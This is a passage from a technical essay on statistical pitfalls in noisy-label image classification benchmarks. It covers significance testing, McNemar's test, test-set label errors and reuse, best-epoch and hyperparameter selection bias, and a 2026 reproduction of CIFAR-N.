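Tuning is another influence that the columns share. Wei and colleagues ran CORES*, ELR+ and DivideMix with their default settings. If a method's default suits CIFAR-10N badly, the method will do worse in all five columns. Adding more columns of the same kind would make the result look more certain without correcting the poor setting. If the errors in five columns have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 1.7 independent columns.

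Results on a different dataset are a better check. CORES* won five columns on CIFAR-10N, but on CIFAR-100N it scores 55.72% against 66.72% for ELR+, a loss of 11 points. It also loses on both datasets with clean labels. The five wins support the claim that CORES* is better on CIFAR-10N under these settings, but not that it is better in general.

The comparison between DivideMix and PES is more mixed. DivideMix wins five of the eight columns and PES wins three, but only three of the gaps pass an uncorrected test. Of those three, DivideMix leads on clean CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100N, and PES leads on clean CIFAR-100. No gap passes on the five noisy label sets of CIFAR-10N, so the 5–3 count is not good evidence that either method is better there.

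### Objections to significance tests

A gap can pass a significance test and still be too small to matter. If two methods both have a standard deviation of 0.03 points, as CORES* does on Random 3, five runs of each are enough for a gap of 0.044 points to pass, which is between four and five test images. With enough runs, almost any two methods will differ at the 5% level, since two different training procedures rarely have exactly the same average accuracy.

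It helps to report an interval for the gap and to decide in advance how large a gap would be useful. For DivideMix and PES on CIFAR-100N, the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.38 points. The gap passes the test, but the data don't settle the question for someone who would switch methods only for a full point. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* also recommends using intervals to weigh the strength of evidence, rather than as a threshold for truth. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* advises authors to avoid the word "significant" and to state the p-value, the threshold and the decision instead.

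With few runs, the opposite mistake is more common: reading a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal. The interval for PES's lead on the Worst labels runs from −0.40 to 0.64 points, so either method could be better by a margin that noisy-label papers would report as an improvement. Showing that two methods are practically equal requires the whole interval to lie within a range of differences too small to matter.

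In a reinforcement learning example from Colas and colleagues, two versions of an algorithm scored 3,523 and 4,905 with five runs each, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that, with five runs each, the test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. With ten runs each, the p-value was 0.0037. Researchers who add runs in this way should fix the final number in advance, because adding runs until the result is significant would raise the false positive rate well above 5%.

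Welch's test also assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed, which an occasional failed run would violate. In Colas and colleagues' simulations, the false-alarm rate rose to about 10% in some comparisons involving a skewed distribution, even with many runs. They suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when the distribution is in doubt. At that level, DivideMix's lead on CIFAR-100N would not be significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

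Tests that don't assume a normal distribution aren't necessarily safer with few runs. Koyun applied the bootstrap, a resampling method, to five differences, but Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs. They also advise against using permutation tests, which shuffle the runs between the two methods, with fewer than ten.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the ranking of the runs. With three runs per method, its smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so it can never show a significant difference at the 5% level. With five runs it can, but it gives too many false positives when one distribution is skewed and the other isn't, and more runs make this worse. Welch's test was among the most robust in the simulations.

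Despite these problems, comparing averages alone is worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari 100k, a set of video games for testing learning algorithms. They found that if researchers compare averages from five runs per game, a change that only adds random noise looks like an improvement about half the time. When Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty, several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed.

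Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the runs after dropping the top and bottom quarters. In noisy-label benchmarks, this would keep one failed run from deciding a ranking. If one failed run explains ELR+'s large deviation on the Worst labels, its interquartile mean would be about 91.8%, ahead of CORES*. But papers still need to report the dropped runs, because a user who can train only once should know that the run may fail.

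Papers could solve several of these problems by printing the accuracy of every run. Colas and colleagues recommend showing every run when there are fewer than about ten, and five accuracies take up little more space than a mean and a deviation. Readers could then see whether a large deviation came from one failed run or from general instability. If the methods were also trained on the same noise realisations, readers could do a paired test, which the means and deviations alone don't allow.

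## Can 10,000 test images separate methods a fraction of a point apart?

A test set of 10,000 images can usually separate two trained networks that are 0.3 to 0.4 points apart on CIFAR-10, or about 0.8 points apart on CIFAR-100. With smaller gaps, a different 10,000 images of the same kind could easily reverse their ranking. Welch's test doesn't account for this risk, because every run uses the same test images.

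### The uncertainty that more seeds can't remove

If a network classifies new images correctly with probability $p$, its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With 10,000 test images, the binomial standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.22 points at 95% accuracy and 0.46 points at 70%. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.43 and ±0.90 points.

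Averaging over many seeds removes only part of this uncertainty. Some images are hard for nearly every run, so a test set that happens to contain many of them lowers every run's score. For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.23 points for a single run. Luck on borderline images, which averaging removes, accounts for 0.145 points. The remaining uncertainty is √(0.23² − 0.145²), or 0.18 points, however many networks one trains.

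### Comparing two models on the same images

The gap between two models is more certain than either accuracy, because hard images tend to lower both scores. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap at all. Let $b$ be the share of images that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}} .$$

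If two models are tested on the same 10,000 images and exactly one of them is right on 4% of those images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.20 points. It would be 0.31 points if the models each had 95% accuracy and were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images.

A figure of 4% is realistic, since Jordan's error rates imply that exactly one of two runs of the same training is right on about 4.2% of the test images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks, averaging 96.8% accuracy, from an automated search for good designs. Exactly one of a pair was right on only 2.5% of the images, against the 6.2% expected if their errors were independent. For 66 ImageNet models averaging 75.6% accuracy, the figure was 15%, against an expected 38%. Accuracies on CIFAR-100N are often around 70%, so 15% may be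 a reasonable guess there too.

### McNemar's test

If two networks are equally good, each should win about half of the images on which exactly one is right. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the formula

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B},$$

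where $n_A$ is the number of images that only A gets right and $n_B$ the number that only B gets right. The gap is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

Suppose method A classifies 9,520 of the 10,000 test images correctly and method B classifies 9,500. A alone is right on 210 images, and B alone is right on 190. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is 19²/400, or 0.90. Significance at the 5% level requires 3.84, so A's lead of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Even a split of 220 to 180, a lead of 0.4 points, gives 3.80 and narrowly misses the threshold.

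A smaller lead can be significant if there are fewer images that only one of the models gets right. Yadav and Bottou (2019) give an example in *Cold Case* where one classifier alone is right on 40 images and the other alone on 10. The lead is only 30 images, but the test statistic is 16.8. They calculate that the result would remain significant even as one of 4,545 comparisons. With a split of 215 to 185, the same lead would give a statistic of 2.1, which is not significant.

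| Images on which exactly one model is right | Example | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest lead that passes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yadav and Bottou's example | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 250 | similar CIFAR-10 networks, 96.8% accuracy | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 400 | roughly two runs of Jordan's training | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | average pair of ImageNet models, scaled to 10,000 images | 0.39 | 0.78 |

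Leads at the top of CIFAR-10N are now much smaller than this. *XMix* (2026), which builds on an earlier method, ProMix, reports 97.7% on the Aggregate labels, 97.5% on Random 1 and 96.4% on Worst, compared with 97.7%, 97.4% and 96.3% for ProMix. A lead of 0.1 points between two single networks would pass only if there were at most 20 images that just one of them classified correctly, far fewer than for two runs of Jordan's training. On CIFAR-100N, XMix leads by 74.2% to 73.8%, which would pass only if there were fewer than 400 such images.

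### What changes with several runs?

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, not two methods. Dietterich warns that it doesn't directly measure variation from the choice of training set or from randomness in training. Pooling the counts from five pairs of runs doesn't solve this, because five passes over the same 10,000 images are not the same as 50,000 different images.

With several runs, the uncertainty about images and the uncertainty about seeds can be added. Let $p_{A,i}$ be the probability that a run of method A gets image $i$ right, and let $s_A$ be the standard deviation of A's accuracy between runs. With $k$ independent runs of each method, the variance of the average gap is approximately

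$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})}{n} + \frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k} .$$

The first part depends on how differently the two methods perform from image to image, and only more test images can reduce it. The second part is the squared standard error from Welch's test, which shrinks with more runs.

Welch's test is enough to support the claim that method A beats method B on these 10,000 images, averaged over seeds. Readers usually want to know whether A beats B on new images of the same kind, and that claim has to allow for variance from the choice of test images as well as from the seeds.

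For example, DivideMix's lead over PES on CIFAR-100N was 0.77 points, with a standard error of 0.26, and it passed an uncorrected Welch's test. If the choice of test images adds an uncertainty of 0.3 points, the total standard error rises to 0.40, and the lead falls from 3.0 standard errors to 1.9. The 0.3 is an assumption, since the real value depends on which images each method got right, and a table of means doesn't show that.

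Researchers who save their networks' predictions can estimate the image part directly. For each image, they subtract the share of B's runs that were right from the share of A's, then resample the images many times to see how much the average difference varies. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) used this kind of resampling to compare single classifiers on MNIST and found no significant differences among three of the best.

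### Wrong labels in the test set

Some of the official test labels that noisy-label benchmarks treat as correct are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for label errors. For the CIFAR sets, they trained a network on the training images, then fine-tuned it on part of the test set and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with different parts until every test image had a prediction. They then used these predictions to flag suspicious labels with an algorithm called confident learning.

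Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged image and chose the official label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted the official label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose only that label.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the algorithm | 275 | 2,235 |
| Confirmed as wrong | 54 (0.54%) | 585 (5.85%) |
| – majority chose the suggested label | 18 | 318 |
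| – majority chose both labels | 0 | 20 |
| – majority chose neither label | 4 | 37 |
| – no majority | 32 | 210 |

These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag. On ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images and found problems with about 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

The test-label error rates are large compared with the gaps between leading methods. At 97.7% accuracy, XMix's predictions differ from the official labels on 230 CIFAR-10 test images, and up to 54 of those differences could be due to faulty labels. On CIFAR-100N its predictions differ on 2,580 images, of which up to 585 could have faulty labels. XMix's lead over ProMix is at most ten images on the three CIFAR-10N sets above and 40 on CIFAR-100N, so a small difference in how the two methods handle mislabelled test images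 could create or hide that lead.

Many other images are ambiguous. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. A randomly chosen annotator's answer for each image differs from the official label 5.1% of the time. The best noisy-label methods match the official labels on more than 94.9% of images, so the last few tenths of a point may partly reflect how well a method reproduces the original annotators' choices.

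Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the wrong labels didn't change the ranking of established models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But when 34 ImageNet models were scored only on the mislabelled images, the one that agreed most with the wrong labels came 29th on the corrected labels, and the one that agreed least came first. Larger models seem to learn the annotators' systematic mistakes.

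They report the same pattern for 13 CIFAR-10 models, but only 18 CIFAR-10 images had a clear correction, so a single image changes accuracy on that subset by 5.6 points. The ImageNet result is much stronger because it is based on 1,428 images. In principle, a noisy-label method could even lose accuracy by not learning a systematic mistake that also appears in the test labels.

### When a whole field uses the same test set

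Thousands of papers have used the CIFAR-10 test set, and researchers tend to keep ideas that score well on it, so methods could become suited to those 10,000 images over time without improving on other images. According to theory that Mania and colleagues summarise, if $k$ models are chosen independently of a test set of $n$ images, the largest error in their accuracies is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, or about 2.6 points for 1,000 models on CIFAR-10. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case, or about 32 points for the same number of models.

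In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether this had happened. They collected about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. All 30 models they tested did worse on the new images. The accuracy of common networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and that of the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%.

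These drops are too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen. Later models dropped the least, whereas overfitting to the old test set should have made them drop the most, since their designers had more old scores to learn from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with more models, found that each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The team concludes that the new images are probably slightly harder.

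The overall ranking also changed little, but this is mainly true of models that were far apart. In the 2018 results, 16 pairs of adjacent models were at most 0.2 points apart on the old test set, and eight of them swapped places on the new one. Only one of the 13 pairs with larger gaps swapped. Some of these swaps must be due to chance, because the new set's 2,000 images give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 92% accuracy.

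A small gap on one test set can also understate a method's advantage. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the old test set and about 1.5 points on the new one.

The retest also found about 800 old test images that were near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, mostly in the training set. Most classifiers got 99 to 100% of these right, so the duplicates do little to separate good models trained on clean labels. They may matter more in noisy-label benchmarks, where the matching training image can have a wrong label. A network that memorises that label will probably give the same wrong answer for the test image.

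Later studies suggest that broad rankings hold up when a test set is reused. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been released. One network's error rose from 0.82% on the usual test set to 1.08% on these digits, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. The public rankings, which contestants could see while they worked, were a good guide to the final rankings, which used hidden data.

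Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned eight CIFAR-10 networks on test images. The average ranking stayed the same, even for two networks only 0.03 points apart. But when they tuned only the lower-ranked of those two this way, it moved ahead of the other.

Reusing test images does less harm than the theory allows, partly because models make many of the same errors. Mania and colleagues calculate that the similarity among their CIFAR-10 networks lets researchers test about ten times as many models before the scores become unreliable. Yadav and Bottou point out that comparisons between models on the same images stay valid longer than the accuracies themselves.

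This protection has limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that benchmarks with several criteria can need far larger test sets to stay reliable under repeated use, and demonstrates simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks.

None of these retests covered noisy-label methods. Researchers could score their already trained networks on the new CIFAR-10 images, published as CIFAR-10.1, but 2,000 images are too few to detect small gaps. If exactly one of two networks is right on 8% of the images, one network must lead by at least 1.3 points for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test.

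## How much can the choice of epoch and hyperparameters add to a reported score?

If 20 settings of a method are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, reporting the highest score adds about 0.37 points on average. Reporting the best epoch of each run can add more. For ELR+ on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, it added 1.2 points compared with choosing the epoch using held-out training data. Leads at the top of CIFAR-10N are often only 0.1 points, so how a score is chosen can matter more than the method.

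### Why the highest score is too high

Picking the best of several settings favours lucky runs, just as picking the best of several seeds does. If $k$ scores are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest is on average $\mu + m_k\sigma$, where

$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx .$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ scores all lie below $x$.

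| Scores to choose from | Expected excess of the highest | Excess if $\sigma$ is 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56$\sigma$ | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16$\sigma$ | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54$\sigma$ | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.87$\sigma$ | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51$\sigma$ | 0.50 |

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Even a small search over them can take 20 trials, for example when four learning rates are combined with five values of one other setting.

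In practice, some settings are better than others. If their true averages vary with standard deviation $\tau$, the highest score lies about $m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average, and a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that excess is real. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.2 points, the best of 20 scores is 0.53 points above average, half of it real and half luck. Rerunning the best-scoring setting with new seeds would keep the real half and lose the rest. But if the search used the test images, a setting that happens to suit those images would keep that advantage in the reruns too.

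### Choosing an epoch

The scores at different epochs of a run are correlated, because the network changes little from one epoch to the next. If every pair of epochs had a correlation of $\rho$, the excess would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of 20 epochs would add 0.12 points instead of 0.37. Real correlations are stronger between neighbouring epochs than between distant ones, so the number of epochs alone doesn't determine the excess.

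Averaging over more runs doesn't remove the bias from reporting each run's best epoch. That choice raises every run's score, so the mean of five runs is too high by the same amount as a single run. The "±" doesn't measure this bias and can even shrink, because the highest of 20 independent scores has only about half the standard deviation of a single score.

Picking the best epoch inflates both methods' scores equally if they fluctuate equally from epoch to epoch. Otherwise the less stable method gains more. Suppose two equally good methods each have ten effectively independent epochs, and their scores fluctuate with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 points. Their best scores will be too high by 0.46 and 0.15 points on average, which gives the less stable method a lead of 0.31 points.

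### Luck or memorisation?

With noisy labels, the best epoch can also beat the last one because the network has really become worse. Validation-selected accuracy helps to separate the two causes. If $B$, $V$ and $L$ are the best, validation-selected and last accuracies, then

$$B - L = (V - L) + (B - V).$$

The epoch for $V$ is chosen without using the test scores, so a large $V-L$ must reflect a real decline. The remainder, $B-V$, includes both the gain from luck and the loss in score from stopping at a worse epoch because the validation labels are noisy. It is therefore a rough upper limit on the inflation.

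Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured $V$ and $L$ on CIFAR. They held out 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training images for validation and repeated each experiment three times. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy had an accuracy of 74.18 ± 2.27% at the end of training and 90.09 ± 0.41% for the validation-selected network. Memorisation lowered the final accuracy by almost 16 points, far more than chance could explain.

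Choosing the epoch by validation adds little for methods that resist memorisation. Under the same noise, Co-teaching scored 92.18% at the last epoch and 92.42% at the epoch chosen by validation. With 20% noise, GCE scored slightly higher at the last epoch, at 95.02% against 94.81%. The gain was much larger for an objective called DMI. With 40% noise, its last-epoch accuracy was 41.60 ± 29.08%, so at least one run must have collapsed, while the networks chosen by validation averaged 91.10%.

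Chen and colleagues don't give the best test accuracy, so $B-V$ can't be calculated from their results. The 1.2 points for ELR+ come from one method at one noise level.

### Three rules, three winners

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* presents LNMBench, which reports all three accuracies. The benchmark covers cross-entropy and ten noisy-label methods on seven medical image datasets, four with synthetic noise and three with real labelling errors. Each experiment uses three seeds. $V$ comes from the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, and $L$ is an average over the last few epochs.

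The table shows results on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with 20% instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching+ is a variant of Co-teaching that trains only on images where its two networks disagree.

| Method | Best | Validation-selected | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | **96.13 ± 0.65** | 92.85 ± 1.03 | 90.33 ± 0.27 |
| SCE | 95.10 ± 0.45 | **95.10 ± 0.89** | 87.37 ± 2.54 |
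| Co-teaching+ | 94.00 ± 0.37 | 92.21 ± 1.14 | **92.30 ± 0.27** |
| Cross-entropy | 93.34 ± 1.24 | 93.39 ± 1.24 | 86.00 ± 0.61 |
| Mean of all 11 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 87.8 |

Each rule for choosing the epoch puts a different method first among the 11. On average, accuracy is 4.3 points lower at the last epoch than at the validation-selected epoch, and 1.6 points higher at the best epoch. The gain from reporting the best epoch is zero for SCE, 3.3 points for DivideMix and 5.1 points for DISC, which selects and corrects labels image by image. A table of best accuracies would therefore inflate DISC's score far more than SCE's.

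The results with 90% symmetric noise come closest to showing the effect of epoch selection alone, because none of the methods learns anything useful. On PathMNIST, last accuracy averages 8.0% and validation-selected accuracy 7.8%, both below the roughly 11% expected from guessing, yet best accuracy averages 15.0%. CoDis, another relative of Co-teaching, has the highest best accuracy (24.5%) and the lowest last accuracy (1.6%). It ranks first because of an epoch that could only be found using the test labels.

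Whether a method helps at all can depend on the rule for choosing the epoch. In DRTiD, a set of eye photographs, community health workers supplied the noisy labels and experts supplied the correct ones. SCE trails cross-entropy by 2.6 points on best accuracy (58.85% to 61.46%) and by 4.3 on validation-selected accuracy. On last accuracy, it leads by 9.7 points (56.01% to 46.36%). On this dataset, SCE helps when the network trains to the end, but stopping cross-entropy early gives a better network.

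Some of the LNMBench figures are inconsistent. Best accuracy is the highest at any epoch, so validation-selected accuracy from the same run can't exceed it, but cross-entropy's does, slightly, in the table above. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, DivideMix has a validation-selected accuracy of 90.46% and a best accuracy of 84.99% with 50% instance-dependent noise. The figures may come from separate runs or contain copying errors. Gaps of a point or two in these tables are weak evidence, but the decline from memorisation is often much larger.

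Validation-selected accuracy can also vary a lot between runs. For Co-teaching on PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, its standard deviation is 5.00 points, compared with 0.09 for best accuracy. The runs probably stopped at epochs of very different quality.

### Can noisy labels choose the right network?

It may seem odd to judge a network by labels that are partly wrong. With symmetric noise, however, the errors lower every network's score in a predictable way. A prediction matches the noisy label if it is correct and the label is intact, or if it is wrong and the label happens to contain the same mistake. For true accuracy $A$, noise rate $\epsilon$ and $K$ classes, the expected accuracy on noisy labels is

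$$\tilde{A} = A(1-\epsilon) + (1-A)\frac{\epsilon}{K-1} = \frac{\epsilon}{K-1} + A\left(1-\frac{\epsilon K}{K-1}\right).$$

This is linear in $A$ and increases with $A$ as long as the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes. With enough validation images, the better network therefore always scores higher.

Chen and colleagues prove, for a wider range of noise, that a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, $1-\epsilon$, and that any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches this maximum also approaches perfect true accuracy. The proof assumes that the chance of each label error depends only on the true class and not on the image, that the correct label in every class is more common than any single wrong one, and that training could produce a perfect classifier.

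The theorem identifies the best possible classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that noisy validation will rank two imperfect ones correctly. In the common asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 40% of birds have the label "airplane". Suppose that network A mistakes 30 of 1,000 birds for airplanes, while network B mistakes 20 for frogs. B is better, but the noisy label matches the correct answer 60% of the time, "airplane" 40% of the time, and "frog" never. On average, A's mistakes reduce its matches by six and B's by 12. Noisy validation would therefore score A higher, because its mistakes resemble the errors in the labels.

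Human labels also violate the first condition, because people make more mistakes on ambiguous images. A network that learns the annotators' habits can therefore score misleadingly well on validation labels from the same annotators.

Even with symmetric noise, small gaps in true accuracy are hard to detect on a noisy validation set. At 40% noise and ten classes, each point of true accuracy adds 0.56 points of accuracy on the noisy labels, so a true gap of 0.3 points shrinks to 0.17. A network with 95% true accuracy matches about 57% of the noisy labels, and on 5,000 validation images that figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, four times the 0.17-point gap.

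Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 4% of the images, as with two runs of Jordan's training, the standard error of the gap is about 0.23 points, and validation picks the better network about 77% of the time. Clean labels for the same 5,000 images would raise that rate only to about 86%, so the small number of images is as much of a problem as the noise. The validation set would need about 37,000 images, most of the CIFAR-10 training set, for the 0.17-point gap to reach two standard errors.

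Noisy validation labels can still reveal large differences. The 16-point drop in accuracy with cross-entropy in Chen and colleagues' experiment would be about 9 points on noisy labels, which is easy to detect with 5,000 images. Noisy validation is good enough to stop a network before it memorises many wrong labels, but not to choose between epochs or hyperparameters whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

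On Clothing1M, Chen and colleagues compared selecting networks with 14,000 clean validation images and with 14,000 noisy ones. The selected cross-entropy networks scored 68.99% with clean validation and 69.12% with noisy validation, and the DivideMix networks scored 74.65% and 74.18%. Chen and colleagues call these results comparable, which is fair for choosing a usable network, but the 0.47-point difference for DivideMix is more than nine times ELR+'s lead over it on this dataset.

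### When one method gets more tuning

Rerunning with new seeds removes the luck from a hyperparameter search, but the comparison is still unfair if one method was tuned more than the other. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 settings brought a real gain of 0.26 points over an average setting. If only the new method is tuned this way and the baseline keeps its default values, the new method can win even if the two are equally good when properly tuned. Fregonara and colleagues reversed the order of two networks in this way.

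Englesson and Azizpour gave each training objective the same tuning budget. For each one, they tried 15 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) at 40% noise, then five or six values of any settings specific to that objective at each noise level. The best learning rates for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.005 to 0.1, so using a single learning rate for all objectives would have put some at a serious disadvantage.

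Even with an equal budget, choices such as the length of training can favour some methods. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, GCE beats another robust objective, NCE+RCE, by 39.1% to 35.0% after 200 epochs, but NCE+RCE wins by 57.5% to 51.7% when training lasts 400 epochs. Englesson and Azizpour used 400 epochs for every objective so that the slow ones could finish learning.

They also chose the settings on clean validation labels, which a user with only noisy data would not have. They argue that any benefit is the same for all methods because all share the setup. But an objective with several settings of its own may gain more from accurate validation than cross-entropy, which has none.

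In their WebVision experiment, the hyperparameter search may have slightly inflated the reported score. After the search, they ran the winning configuration four more times with new seeds and reported five runs, so the average apparently included the winning run from the search. If the search used the same images as the final score and its 15 settings were equally good, that run would be about 1.7 standard deviations too high, which would raise the five-run mean for GJS by about 0.12 points. This hardly matters for its lead of more than 7 points over cross-entropy, but it would matter for a lead of 0.2.

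Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025, *crowd-hpo*) studied tuning for a related problem, in which several annotators label the same item and the method receives each label with its annotator's identity. They tested 50 configurations of each of 13 methods on 35 datasets (five collections, each with seven versions of the labels). They then trained each chosen configuration five times, with new initial weights each time.

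Herde and colleagues found that tuning changed how methods ranked. On one set of news articles, crowd-layer was best with default settings but fifth after tuning on clean labels, while madl rose from ninth to first. Default settings did poorly for all the methods. Choosing hyperparameters with noisy labels gave results fairly close to choosing them with true labels, especially when they averaged the rankings from several noisy criteria. Their datasets are small and often have several labels per item, so this may work less well on CIFAR with one noisy label per image. Of 15 earlier studies they list, only two tuned every method on every dataset, and both used true labels.

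*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* keeps its learning-rate search separate from the reported runs. The team trained two models at each of six learning rates on 90% of the training images and scored them on the noisy labels of the other 10%. They also tried two rates next to the best one. The search did not use the test set or the seeds of the reported runs. Every reported run ends at a fixed epoch, and the paper gives each run's accuracy. Luck in the search therefore cannot carry over into the reported scores.

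However, the fixed endpoint weakens the baseline. Training continues well past the peak in test accuracy, because the paper is about networks that have memorised their wrong labels. On the Worst labels of CIFAR-10N, removing suspicious images and retraining raises accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%. The five original runs all lie between 71.7% and 72.4%, so run-to-run variance does not explain the gain. But part of the gain comes from comparing with a network that trained for too long, and stopping the baseline early would probably have narrowed the gap.

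### The case for reporting the best epoch

Reporting best accuracy is reasonable because it separates a method for learning with noisy labels from the rule for stopping training, while validation-selected accuracy mixes the two. If a method produces an excellent network at epoch 60 and a small noisy validation set picks epoch 90, the lower score is due to the validation set. LNMBench therefore treats best accuracy as an upper bound on what the model can do. Users with some clean labels might come close to that bound, and Clothing1M, for example, includes 14,000 clean validation images. Reporting the best epoch also allows comparison with the many older papers that did the same.

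Last accuracy isn't a neutral measure either, because it depends on how long training runs. Cross-entropy also scores lower on it because of a decline that a user could avoid by stopping early.

The defence is stronger for large gaps than for small ones. If one method's best epoch is 5 points above another's on CIFAR, luck is an unlikely explanation. But the best epoch's score overstates what a method can reach, and does so by more when accuracy varies more from epoch to epoch, so a lead of 0.3 points may only mean that the leading method's accuracy is less stable.

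Researchers can estimate the accuracy a method can reach without the bias of choosing the epoch on the same images used for scoring. They can choose the epoch on one half of the test images, score the network on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. As in Jordan's split-half test, luck on one half mostly doesn't carry over to the other. Choosing the epoch still requires clean labels, so the result estimates what a method could reach with good validation data, which is what defenders of best accuracy want to know. This needs no extra training, only the saved predictions from each epoch.

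## Can accuracies from different papers be compared?

Unless it is large, a gap between accuracies from two papers is weak evidence that one method is better, because two teams can train the same method on the same labels and get results several points apart. When Hudovernik and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-N benchmark, plain cross-entropy rose from 77.69% to 83.91% on the Worst labels and Co-teaching fell from 83.83% to 80.92%, which reversed their order.

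### The 2026 reproduction of CIFAR-N

The reproduction appeared in January 2026 in ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research. The team tested three claims by Wei and colleagues. They confirmed the first two, that human labelling errors differ from synthetic errors with the same transition matrix and that networks memorise the human errors faster. Their numbers for the first claim were slightly different.

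The third claim was that noisy-label methods do worse with human labels than with synthetic ones. Vovk, one of the team's five members, writes in the code repository that they confirmed this too, "but not with their supposed hyperparameter setup". The set-up that Wei and colleagues describe trains ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that drops to 0.01 at epoch 50. DivideMix, ELR+ and CORES* used their own default settings. Vovk's repository has separate scripts for the paper's set-up, for what it calls the original hyperparameters, and for the team's own version of the benchmark. Its results table doesn't show which script produced the results or how many runs there were.

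Even in the original results, the third claim had exceptions. ELR did better with human labels on all five noisy label sets of CIFAR-10N, and five of the 11 methods in the comparison did slightly better with them on CIFAR-100. DivideMix's row in that comparison seems to be shifted by one column. It shows a gap of 0.29 points on the Worst labels, but the accuracies elsewhere in the paper give 0.99.

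### Original and reproduced accuracies

The table below covers the ten methods with figures from both sides. Among them, PES stops training different layers of the network at different times, VolMinNet estimates the transition matrix, and CAL is designed for noise that depends on the image. The original figures for SOP+ come from *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, and the other original figures come from Wei and colleagues.

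| Method | Worst, original | Worst, reproduced | CIFAR-100N, original | CIFAR-100N, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.69 ± 1.55 | 83.91 ± 0.08 | 55.50 ± 0.66 | 61.19 ± 0.51 |
| Co-teaching | 83.83 ± 0.13 | 80.92 ± 0.43 | 60.37 ± 0.27 | 54.48 ± 0.27 |
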